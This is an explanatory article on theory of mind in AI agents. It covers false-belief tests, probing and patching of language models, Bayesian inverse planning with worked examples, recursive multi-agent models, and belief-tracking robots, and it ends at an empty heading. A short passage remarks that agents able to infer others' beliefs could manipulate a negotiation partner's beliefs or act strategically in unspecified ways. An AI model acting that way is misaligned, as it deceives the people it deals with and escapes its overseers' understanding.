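# Engineered and emergent theory of mind in AI agents

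## Modelling another mind, by design or by training

Theory of mind, which psychologists also call mentalizing, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and so predict or explain their behaviour. Most of its uses are mundane. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), an onlooker sees a woman searching through her purse and infers that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. An AI agent, meaning a program that pursues goals by acting in an environment or a conversation, can acquire this ability in two ways. Its designers can build a part for it, such as a table of who believes what, or the ability can arise in a neural network trained for something else, such as predicting the next word of a text. The resulting systems fail in different ways, and outsiders can check some of them far more easily than others.

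The term "theory of mind" comes from primatology. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, showed a chimpanzee videotapes of a struggling human actor to find out whether the animal inferred states such as purpose. They called this a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and the inferences yield predictions about behaviour. Wimmer and Perner (1983), in *Beliefs about beliefs*, gave the field its standard test. Children watched a character put an object in one place, saw it moved while the character was away, and had to point to where the character would look for it. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly on both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds' errors came with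 a failure to remember the original place.

### Sally and Anne

The best-known version of the test dates from 1985, and *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) retells it. Two girls are in a room, Sally with a basket and Anne with a box. Sally drops a marble into the basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. Sally then comes back for her marble, and the test-taker must say where she will look for it.

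Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see the marble being moved to the box. A respondent who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is and ignored Sally's belief. Any test in which the right answer follows a character's outdated belief instead of the truth is a false-belief task. Testers usually add two control questions, asking where the marble is now and where it was at the start. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* that these guard against answers that are right by chance.

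"Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" is a first-order belief. A second-order belief is a belief about a belief, which can be tested by asking where Anne thinks Sally will look. This test is weak because the answer is again the basket, so a respondent could ignore Anne and still be right. If Sally watches through the keyhole without Anne noticing, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will still expect her to look in the basket. Perner and Wimmer used the same device in a 1985 story that *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) recounts. John and Mary each learn separately that an ice-cream van has left the park for the church, but John does not know that Mary has heard. Children of six and seven could say where John thinks Mary goes for ice cream.

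Another reason that counting the verbs in a question can overstate its difficulty is that several layers of belief can depend on the same event. If four friends together watch a cake go into a cupboard, a question about where the first thinks the second thinks the third thinks the fourth thinks the cake is has four layers of belief, but a single event settles them all. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a question's effective order by extending the chain of believers one link at a time (the first friend, then the first about the second, and so on), finding the latest event that settles the belief for each partial chain, and counting the distinct events. In Hi-ToM, a published benchmark with questions nested four deep, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four.

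### Who chose the variables, and who filled them in

Any system that correctly answers the question about Sally presumably contains something that represents where Sally thinks the marble is. In an engineered model of others, the designers chose the variables that represent another agent's mental states. An emergent model of others consists of internal states that track those mental states, although nobody designed or trained any part of the system for that purpose. There are also cases in between, because one party can choose a variable and another can supply its content.

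Hand-built systems are at one end of the range, and their designers choose the variables and write the rules that fill them in. Mao and colleagues describe one that observes a person walking across a campus to find lunch. It infers how much the person wants each food truck, and where the person thinks each truck is, by working out which desires and beliefs would make the route sensible (inverse planning). In a learned module, the designers set aside part of a network for modelling others and leave its content to training. Google DeepMind's ToMnet observes agents moving about a small grid and learns what to record about each one to predict its next moves. A hybrid divides the work between a language model and an explicit structure. In HOPTRACE, built by You and colleagues, a language model reads a story once and records who had access to each event, and an ordinary program then looks up the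 answers. Fully emergent systems are at the other end. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines one of these, the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has no part reserved for beliefs. It answers false-belief questions using components that detect when a representation no longer matches the current state of the world.

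That last result makes the word "emergent" harder to apply. Sahin and colleagues call the mechanism domain-general because it responds to outdated representations of any kind, not only those in minds, though they leave open whether the model also has computations specific to belief. A designer would have written a variable named "Sally's belief", but training seems to have produced a broader mechanism that serves the same function in this story. Whether that counts as a model of another mind depends partly on the definition.

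Designers' labels are also unreliable once training supplies the content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, discusses networks that must make every prediction through a layer of named, human-chosen concepts. If the list of concepts is too limited, accuracy drops. Later designs recovered the accuracy by giving the layer more capacity, but this also let in information that no one can interpret. A slot labelled "belief" in a learned module could have the same problem.

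Psychologists disagree about how people infer what others think and want, and AI developers have borrowed from all sides of the dispute. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes three positions. The first is that people hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires produce action, which for a programmer amounts to choosing a class of cognitive models. The second is that people run their own reasoning as if they were in the other person's position. The third is that part of the brain is specialised for understanding other minds.

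The choice of system starts to matter when an agent acts on the beliefs it attributes to others. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a service robot whose user wrongly believes that a cup is in the drawer. To help, the robot has to track the user's belief separately from the cup's actual location. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) imagines a shopping assistant that sees an extravagant purchase. If it mistakes a celebratory purchase for a careless one, it spoils the occasion, and if it makes the opposite mistake, the customer may overdraw the account. In a negotiation, an agent gains from knowing what the other side believes about its limits, and gains more if it can change that belief.

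The same attribution of belief can be used to help or to mislead. Wimmer and Perner then told the children in their study that the character wanted either to deceive a rival or to inform a friend. Children who had identified the character's belief correctly also worked out, 85% of the time, that he would send the friend to the place where he thought the object was and the rival to the other place, where, unknown to him, it really was. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that AI agents that make better inferences about others can also show more sophisticated strategic behaviour, including conduct that nobody specified. Whoever is responsible for such an agent has reason to want to see what it thinks its user believes, which a good test score does not show.

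### Looking inside a language model

Researchers can read the belief record in a hand-built system directly. A language model has no such record, so describing what researchers examine instead requires some vocabulary.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Inside a layer, attention heads bring information from one token's position to another. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately, and Barez and colleagues associate it with transforming information and recalling facts. Both add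 their output to what is already there:

new activation = old activation + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads in these models can't attend to later text, so the activations at the words "leaves the room" cannot contain anything about Anne moving the marble in the next sentence. To predict where Sally will look, the model needs attention heads at later positions to retrieve the marble's old location, and some mechanism to keep it distinct from the new one.

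A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on many stories, records the activations at some layer, labels each with the place where the character thinks the object is, and fits the classifier. If the probe then does well on new stories, the information is present at that layer. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more. Later layers may never use the information, and the probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with the belief (in stories like Sally's, the believed location is usually the first one mentioned). A flexible enough probe can also fit noise, so researchers train a second one on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first one's.

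Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher runs the second prompt again, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the first run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was enough, in this setting, to produce the change. To test for beliefs, the researcher can use two versions of the Sally story that differ only in whether Sally leaves the room or stays and sees the move. The researcher then copies an activation from the version in which she left into a run on the version in which she stayed. If the answer changes from "box" to "basket", the activation carries information that the model uses to predict where Sally will look.

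Probing and patching can give conflicting results. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe read out spatial information well from a network called BAGEL, but interventions at the same place had no specifically spatial effect. The information seems to have been entangled with the network's general abilities.

Patching also has limits, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) overstates what it can show by crediting it with "definitive causal claims". The result depends on which layer and position the researcher picked. A change in the answer can reveal one route to it while missing others, and an unchanged answer may only mean that the model also holds the same information elsewhere.

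### Reliability, auditability and failure modes

For comparing these designs, a system is reliable if it stays right when the wording, the domain or the partner changes. Wording is the easiest to vary. In one classic task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is in it. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that GPT-3.5 passed many original tasks and failed their altered versions. A change of domain might mean moving from marbles in baskets to a colleague who missed an email. When the partner changes, a system that predicts people will choose well may be right about a careful person and wrong about a hurried one. Mao and colleagues list limited information, limited cognition and lack of time among the conditions that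 current frameworks handle poorly.

Auditing a system means finding the belief it attributes to another agent, changing it and seeing the effect. This is quick with a hand-built record. HOPTRACE returns the events behind each answer, so a reader can see where the answer went wrong. Its program reasons exactly from the records, but a language model wrote those records, so they may contain errors. With a learned module, the designers know where to look for the belief but may not know what the numbers there mean. In a fully emergent system, researchers have to find the belief with a probe and change it with an intervention such as patching, and each new kind of belief may require new research.

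A failure mode is a recurring kind of error together with its visible sign. Answering "box" to the question about Sally while getting the control questions right is the sign of a system that substitutes the facts for her belief. You et al. found a different failure mode in language models of 2026. When these models got a deeply nested question wrong, they had often used the evidence for a shorter chain of believers, so their answer fitted the question with its last links removed. Hand-built models that assume people take sensible routes may mistake a wrong turning for evidence of an unusual destination. The sign of this failure is a confident report of a goal the person never had.

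## Working back from actions to beliefs and goals

Hand-built models that infer beliefs and goals from behaviour usually rely on Bayesian inverse planning. The designer writes a forward model, a program that predicts what someone with given beliefs and a given goal would do. To interpret a person's behaviour, the system runs this model on candidate beliefs and goals and favours those that would have made the behaviour likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this to vision, which has to recover a scene from an image, the reverse of what computer graphics does.

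### From beliefs and goals to actions, and back

The forward model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical description of an agent that has to act without seeing everything that matters. It has six parts, illustrated here with a person fetching a drink from one of two closed cupboards:

- S is the set of possible states of the world, such as "coffee in the far cupboard, tea in the near one, person at the table".
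- A is the set of actions, such as walking to one cupboard or the other.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a changes state s into state s′.
- Ω is the set of observations the person can make, such as seeing tea behind an open door.
- O(o | s′, a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, minus any cost. It depends on the person's goal, g.

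Since the person cannot see through cupboard doors, they act on a belief, b, which gives every state in S a probability. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s that the world might have been in before the action. ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that they add up to one.

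The program then works out Q(a, b, g), the total reward that someone with belief b and goal g can expect from taking action a and choosing well afterwards. A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest Q. To allow for lapses, most models use a softmax rule instead:

P(a | b, g) = exp(β · Q(a, b, g)) / Σₐ′ exp(β · Q(a′, b, g))

The sum covers every available action a′, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

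Bayes' rule inverts the model. For an observer who can see the whole world and has watched n actions, the joint posterior, meaning the probability of each combination of goal and beliefs given the evidence, is

P(g, b₀…bₙ | s₀…sₙ, a₁…aₙ) ∝ P(g) · P(b₀) · ∏ₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) · P(bₜ | bₜ₋₁, aₜ, sₜ)

P(g) and P(b₀) are the priors, the probabilities that the observer gives to each goal and each starting belief before seeing anything. The product ∏ₜ runs over time steps 1 to n. At each step it multiplies the softmax probability of the person's action, aₜ, by the probability that the person's belief changed from bₜ₋₁ to bₜ, given what they could see in state sₜ. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula for an observer who cannot see the whole world, and adds up the results over the states the world might be in. *Overcoming Multi-step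 Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but uses a language model to estimate the action probabilities.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee. One drink is in a near cupboard and the other is in a far cupboard. Walking to the near cupboard lowers the person's utility by 1, and walking to the far one lowers it by 4. Getting the wanted drink adds 10, getting the other adds nothing, and β is 0.5. The person walks to the far cupboard.

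Someone who wants coffee and thinks it is in the far cupboard expects 10 − 4 = 6 from going there and −1 from going to the near one. The softmax rule gives them a 97% chance of walking to the far cupboard. If they think the coffee is in the near cupboard, they expect −4 from the far one and 9 from the near one, and the chance drops to 0.15%. The same numbers apply to someone who wants tea, depending on where they think the tea is.

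| Goal | Belief | Chance of walking to the far cupboard | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, "coffee is far" 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee far, tea near | 97.1% | 49.9% | 89.9% |
| Coffee | Coffee near, tea far | 0.15% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Tea | Coffee far, tea near | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tea | Coffee near, tea far | 97.1% | 49.9% | 10.0% |

With equal priors, the two drinks are still equally likely to be the goal after the walk. The program can infer with near certainty that the person wants whichever drink they believe is in the far cupboard, but not which drink that is.

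An access record, meaning a list of which events each person saw, heard or was told about, can supply the missing piece. If it shows that the person watched someone put the coffee in the far cupboard, the program might start with a 90% probability that they believe "coffee is far". The probability that they want coffee is then

(0.9 × 0.9707 + 0.1 × 0.0015) / (0.9 × 0.9707 + 0.1 × 0.0015 + 0.9 × 0.0015 + 0.1 × 0.9707) ≈ 0.90

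Now suppose the record is wrong, and the person actually saw tea go into the far cupboard and is on the way to get it. The program has the same record and observes the same walk, so it still reports coffee with 90% confidence. It can't detect the error from the walk, because the walk's probability, averaged over all the hypotheses, is 49% with the record, just as it was with equal priors. Nearly all of the program's confidence about the goal came from the record, so the program needs a separate check on whether the record is true.

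### How well the method matches human judgments

Baker and colleagues' 2009 study tested a simpler case, in which the agent knows the whole layout and the observer only has to infer its goal. Participants watched a dot move through a maze and were told that it was an intelligent alien. There were 16 participants in each of the first two experiments and 23 in the third. In the first two experiments, the maze had three possible goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. In the first experiment, participants judged the alien's goal partway along its path. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point.

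Participants' judgments depended on what the alien could have done instead. When the alien went around the wall even though a gap in it offered a shortcut to B, participants thought B was less likely to be the goal than when the wall was solid. The researchers compared three inverse planning models, which differed in their assumptions about goals, and a simple rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. The table shows how closely each model and the rule correlated with the average human judgment.

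| Assumption | Goal partway | Goal in hindsight | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model, so a high correlation is weak evidence that people plan in reverse. Better evidence comes from a few trials in which the last step was ambiguous between A and B and only the earlier path favoured one of them. Both people and the planning models used the earlier path. The results also depend heavily on which assumption the designer chooses, since the one that worked best for judging goals did poorly at predicting routes.

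Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, the study of the person looking for lunch on a campus. In one scenario, a student can see a Korean food truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model made the same inference.

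Across 73 scenarios and 16 participants, the model's correlation with human judgments was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. In a version where the student always knows where the trucks are, the correlations fell to 0.72 and −0.02. Treating walking as effortless also lowered both correlations, to 0.10 in the case of beliefs. People's inferences about beliefs therefore seem to depend on what they think the student wants and how much effort he has spent.

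A rule that predicted ratings directly from the student's movements matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but did worse on desires, at 0.62. However, its ten weights were fitted to this experiment, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. In a second experiment, 176 participants inferred the positions of three hidden food carts from someone's path. The full model reached 0.91, while the movement rule, with 48 new weights, reached only 0.61.

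All of these figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy about real minds. The students were animations, so they had no beliefs for the model to get right. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, a model that matches human observers would make the same mistake.

These inferences can also help an agent decide what to do. Ying and colleagues built a treasure hunt in which a player could either move or watch another player, who knew where to find the items needed to pass the barriers. Watching carried a smaller penalty than moving. Their model watched only while the other player's likely goal made the next steps informative. It finished in 37.2 steps on average, close to the human figure of 37.9. A version that weighed the same penalties but always assumed both players had the same goal took 44.2.

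### People who plan badly

The softmax rule allows for people who know the best action but sometimes fail to take it. Many mistakes happen instead because planning well takes effort. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built this into the forward model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their simulated person searches for a route until a randomly chosen search budget runs out, follows the partial plan to a promising place, and then searches again from there.

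The observing program keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it or does something outside it, so it does not have to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance. After each new observation, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others.

One test used a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key worked only once. In one run, the agent wanted the blue gem but used its key to get closer before collecting the other keys it needed, so it could no longer succeed. When the agent unlocked the door, the planning model still inferred that the blue gem was the goal, because an agent that had not planned far enough ahead could easily make this mistake. In another run, the agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed. A softmax model kept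 giving a high probability to the wrong gem, because it treats undoing a step as ordinary noise. Over ten paths, the planning model's correlation with the average judgment of eight people was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the softmax model, which is promising but based on a very small sample.

Here the researchers also knew each agent's real goal, so they could measure accuracy. After three quarters of each path, the program ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases and, in a simulation of attacks on computer servers, the right goal out of 20 first in 87%. The softmax model scored 33% and 5%, the same as guessing. This comparison favors the new method, because the softmax model's planning calculations had not finished. When the researchers gave it the observed paths in advance, which is impossible in live use, it scored 80% and 100%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from reducing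 the computation needed for planning. On paths made by five human volunteers, the program ranked the right goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in a task of stacking lettered blocks into words.

### Reasoning about someone who reasons about you

In the food-truck and gem-maze models, the person being watched never thinks about the observer. An ordinary POMDP doesn't represent such thoughts, and treats other agents as noise in how the world changes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended it to the interactive POMDP by replacing the set of physical states, S, with S × M, where M is the set of possible models of the other agent. Each state pairs a situation in the world with a hypothesis about the other agent, which can include its rewards, what it can observe and what it believes.

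One example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger that takes away 100. Listening for the tiger's growl uses up 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. In the two-player version, the tiger's position becomes random again whenever either player opens a door, so earlier growls no longer help. A player who treats the other as noise can only discount old growls at a fixed rate. A player who models the other can estimate when the other has heard enough to open a door, and can also listen for the creak of a door opening.

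The other player's beliefs may be about the first player's beliefs, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the models from the lowest level up. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, so it can represent where Sally thinks the marble is. A level-2 agent can represent where Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is.

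The amount of computation grows quickly because predicting another agent means solving that agent's planning problem, and each candidate model of it contains candidate models of its own. With M candidates at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. With ten candidates, that is about 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP over a limited number of future steps is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, so no program can solve every case.

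Designers have to stop at some level of recursion, and the resulting agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. Baker and colleagues describe their food-truck observer as a level-1 model of a level-0 agent. The observer cannot represent a student who walks past the Korean truck to mislead whoever is watching.

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation needed by tracking a limited sample of beliefs at each level instead of all of them. This slows the growth in the number of possible beliefs, but not in the number of possible plans.

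### Missing hypotheses

A Bayesian program divides all its probability among the hypotheses on its list. If the person is walking to the far cupboard for biscuits and biscuits are not on the list, the program still reports coffee at 90%. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) describes the same behaviour in PsychSim, a platform for simulating social interaction. Its agents assume that others are pursuing goals, and they choose among their candidate models of a person even when a random process produced the actions they observe.

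One sign of a missing hypothesis is that even the best candidate makes the behaviour unlikely. The program has to check this before it scales the probabilities to add up to one, because scaling hides it. Another sign is an implausibly low β. In the first maze experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted people's judgments best with β at 0.5, while the model whose goals could change used 2.0, because the fixed-goal model could explain detours only as noise. The biscuit example shows neither sign, since someone who wanted coffee from the far cupboard would walk there too.

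The obvious fix is to consider more candidates, and a PsychSim agent can add them when none of its current ones explains what it sees. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that gets its candidates from the scene. In a game of spelling words with lettered blocks, it proposes "pink" when it sees "i" on top of "n". In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) have a language model read a description of a situation and write out its rules and the possible goals and beliefs. An inverse planner then does the inference. When the language model did the inference from the same written material, its answers were further from people's judgments than the planner's were.

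Longer lists of possible goals have their own risk, because a complicated enough goal fits any path. Someone who makes three small detours on the walk home could be running three errands or just wandering a little. Bayesian models reduce this risk by giving complicated goals lower priors, so an errand becomes the better explanation only when a detour is large or repeated.

Designers can also add "something else" to the list of goals. In the kitchen example, suppose this entry has a prior of 20%, tea and coffee split the rest equally, and a person who wants something else is equally likely to walk to either cupboard. With the 90% access record, the probability of coffee is then 71% instead of 90%. The probability of "something else" is still about 20%, so one walk that fits a listed goal gives little evidence about whether the list is complete.

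### Wrong assumptions about rationality

*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the softmax rule accounts for deviations from the best choice only if they are not systematic. Someone who always opens the far cupboard first out of habit deviates systematically. Random slips tend to cancel out over many observations, but a habit points to the same wrong goal every time, so the program assigns that goal a higher probability as observations accumulate. The surest way to detect this error is to test the program on people whose goals the researchers already know.

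Published tests of a model's fit can leave out irrational behaviour. Baker and colleagues generated 78 food-truck scenarios but excluded five because the student's behaviour was inconsistent with rational agency. The reported correlations therefore don't measure how the model handles such behaviour.

Lowering β makes the program's inferences more cautious. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the same access record, the probability of coffee falls from 90% to 71%. This reduces overconfidence, but it also discards information about people who choose carefully. Modelling the cause of the mistakes, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do, keeps more of that information, provided the model has the right cause. When the agents in the block-stacking task judged their distance from the goal more crudely than the program assumed, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. The researchers attributed part of such losses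 to behaviour so erratic that it revealed little about the goal.

### Goals and beliefs that look the same from outside

In the kitchen, the walk alone left tea and coffee equally likely, and the food truck scenario produced a similar tie. When the student looked behind the building and found an empty parking space, neither the model nor the participants could infer whether he had been hoping for Lebanese or Mexican food.

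More observation often helps. If the person opens the far cupboard, finds tea and walks back to the near one, they probably wanted coffee. Evidence about what the person has seen also helps, and the food-truck model calculates this from the student's line of sight. But some combinations remain indistinguishable however long the program watches. Doubling every reward and cost while halving β leaves all the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the program cannot tell from a person's actions whether they want something badly or just choose carefully. Designers have to assume a value for one of the two.

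### Searches that do not finish

When planning takes too long, the program may just run slowly, or it may return an answer that looks like real uncertainty. In the server-attack simulation, the softmax model whose calculations had not finished gave the true goal a probability of 5%, which was its prior for each of the 20 goals. A user could easily have concluded that the evidence was ambiguous. Users can check by running the search for longer, because a flat result that reflects real ambiguity will stay flat.

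Most repairs replace exact planning with approximate planning. The program in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* updates its estimates from the previous step instead of starting over. In the gem maze, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method took 0.86 seconds per step on average, compared with 154 seconds for the softmax model. However, approximation can leave a hypothesis missing if the program drops the true goal because the first few steps seemed to suggest a different one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program can therefore bring back discarded goals when the person's position makes them plausible again.

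## Belief records in cognitive architectures and robots

The inverse planner in the kitchen example was given a record of what the person had seen. Researchers in robotics and cognitive modelling have worked on systems that build this record from a stream of events. The systems then use it to predict what people will do, mostly without assigning probabilities to what anyone believes.

### One record for each agent

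Most of these systems repeat the same loop. The program perceives an event, decides who else could have perceived it, and updates the records of those agents only. When it needs to predict what someone will do, it consults that person's record instead of its own. If the basket and the box both have lids, the story of Sally and Anne produces these entries for the marble's location:

| Event | Who sees it | Program's own record | Sally's record | Anne's record |
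|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Both | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | Both | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble to the box | Anne | Box | Basket | Box |
| Sally returns | Both | Box | Basket | Box |

Sally's false belief is an entry that the program did not update. If the containers had no lids, she would see the empty basket when she returned, and the program would have to correct her record.

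Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, built this loop into Leonardo, a humanoid robot. If O is the set of observations that the robot's sensors deliver, the person's record receives

O′ = { P(o) : o ∈ O and V(o) = 1 }

V(o) is 1 if the person could see what the robot observed and 0 otherwise. The robot treats anything within a cone in front of the person's head as visible, except what is behind an obstacle the robot can detect. P converts positions from the robot's point of view to the person's. The robot then runs the filtered observations through a second copy of the software it uses to maintain its own beliefs.

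The second copy keeps what the person saw earlier as well as what they can see now. Tagging each object in the robot's own record as visible or invisible to the person would be simpler, but it would capture only what they can see now. In one example, someone swapped the snacks in two boxes and closed the lids while a person was away. When the person came back, the robot updated the second copy to show closed lids but left the snacks in their old places.

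### Rules or simulation

To predict what Sally will do from the entry "marble: basket", a program also needs an account of how beliefs lead to action. Designers have borrowed two methods from psychologists' dispute over how people make such predictions. In the first, based on theory-theory, the designer writes a rule about minds, such as "people look for an object where they think it is". In the second, based on simulation theory, the program runs its own decision process on Sally's recorded belief and her goal, and takes the result as its prediction. Both methods predict that Sally will look in the basket. The designer has to write rules for each kind of situation, whereas simulation works wherever the program can make a decision itself, provided the other person decides in the same way.

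Hiatt and Trafton (2010), in *A Cognitive Model of Theory of Mind*, built their model in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture, which is a general computer model of human faculties such as memory and vision. ACT-R stores knowledge as small facts and if-then rules. The model watches a simulated Sally and Anne play and records who saw each event. When asked about Sally's belief, it first retrieves the most active fact in memory, usually the marble's true location. A rule then checks whether Sally knows that fact. If she doesn't, the model picks the most prominent location where she saw the marble.

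The model uses simulation for a harder story, in which a kitten crawls from one box to the other while Sally is out. Sally wants to put fish under the box without the kitten, so she will choose the box where the kitten now is. The model works out her belief as before, then starts a copy of itself with that belief and the goal of placing the fish.

Hiatt and Trafton wanted the model to develop as children do. It begins at a simulated age of about two and learns from rewards for correct answers, while a separate setting raises the chance that it can carry out the check on Sally's knowledge. They ran the story eight times at each of ten ages and compared the results with a published meta-analysis of children's answers. Age alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 39% in the children's. The higher figure, which they present as a strength, may only mean that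 the simulated children varied less than real ones. They chose how much practice equals a year of age after comparing the results with the children's.

For the kitten story, the model reproduced the results of an earlier study in which 25% of 16 children answered correctly, and 71% did when the question was about the first place Sally would try. To match both numbers, Hiatt and Trafton set the "size" of the simulation to 3 for one question and 1 for the other, which they admit is ad hoc. They tested no new children, so the work shows that these mechanisms can produce the pattern in children's answers, but not whether children use them. Hiatt and Trafton note in *Modeling the Development of Theory of Mind* (2014) that a competing ACT-R model by Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge answers second-order questions.

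ACT-R has also run on robots. Kennedy and Trafton (2007) describe a robot that predicted its human teammate's response to an alarm by simulating what it would do itself. Trafton et al. argue in *ACT-R/E* that the architecture suits this purpose because it models the limits of human cognition. A simulation that forgets things as people do should predict their behavior better than a flawless planner would.

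#### Leonardo's helping tasks

Leonardo infers goals by simulation, using schemas that each link an action to the conditions it needs and the result it should produce. When a person reaches for the lock on box A, the robot matches the movement to its own schema for unlocking. It then follows the chain of schemas upwards, from unlocking the box to opening it to getting the contents. It looks up the contents in the person's belief record, finds cookies, and infers that they are the goal. It then uses its own record, which places the cookies in box B, to plan how to help.

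Breazeal and colleagues tested this on four tasks, the last of which had two parts. A partner working with the experimenters tried to open a locked box, and the participant could help by handing over a matching snack. Twenty people did the tasks, followed by the robot Leonardo. Leonardo could not pick up the snacks, so it pressed buttons that opened one of two small boxes near the partner.

| Situation | People who gave the right snack (of 20) | People who gave the wrong snack | Leonardo |
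|---|---|---|---|
| Partner saw everything | 16 | 2 | Right snack |
| Experimenter swapped the snacks while partner was out | 14 | 3 | Right snack |
| Same, but partner first goes to a third box for a key | 13 | 0 | Right snack |
| Two partners: the one who missed the swap | 14 | 0 | Right snack |
| Two partners: the one who saw the swap | 13 | 4 | Right snack |

Most of the remaining participants helped in another way, such as pointing, or did nothing. The robot's results list one behaviour per task but not the number of runs, so its error rate is unknown. The comparison also favours the robot, because several participants said they had trouble remembering where the snacks were and who believed what. Leonardo had an exact record from ten cameras that tracked reflective markers on the objects and on the partners' headbands and gloves.

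A second study examined whether a learner should interpret a demonstration from the teacher's point of view. The teacher put pegs in the holes of several blocks but left out a blue one, which the learner could see but a barrier hid from the teacher. Of the 20 people who watched a live teacher, 6 concluded that the rule was to fill every hole, 1 excluded the blue block, and 13 gave another answer. Of the 21 who saw only pictures of the finished blocks, 12 excluded the blue block or something similar, and 1 concluded that the rule was to fill every hole.

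A simulated Leonardo learned the rule "fill every hole" when its record of the teacher's beliefs was switched on, and "all but blue" when it was off. Breazeal and colleagues note that the robot's rule matched the most popular human rule in every condition. However, only 30% of participants with a live teacher chose the most popular rule in this task. The two groups of participants also differed in whether they saw any movement, so the teacher's viewpoint may not explain the whole difference between them.

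#### Predicting from past cases

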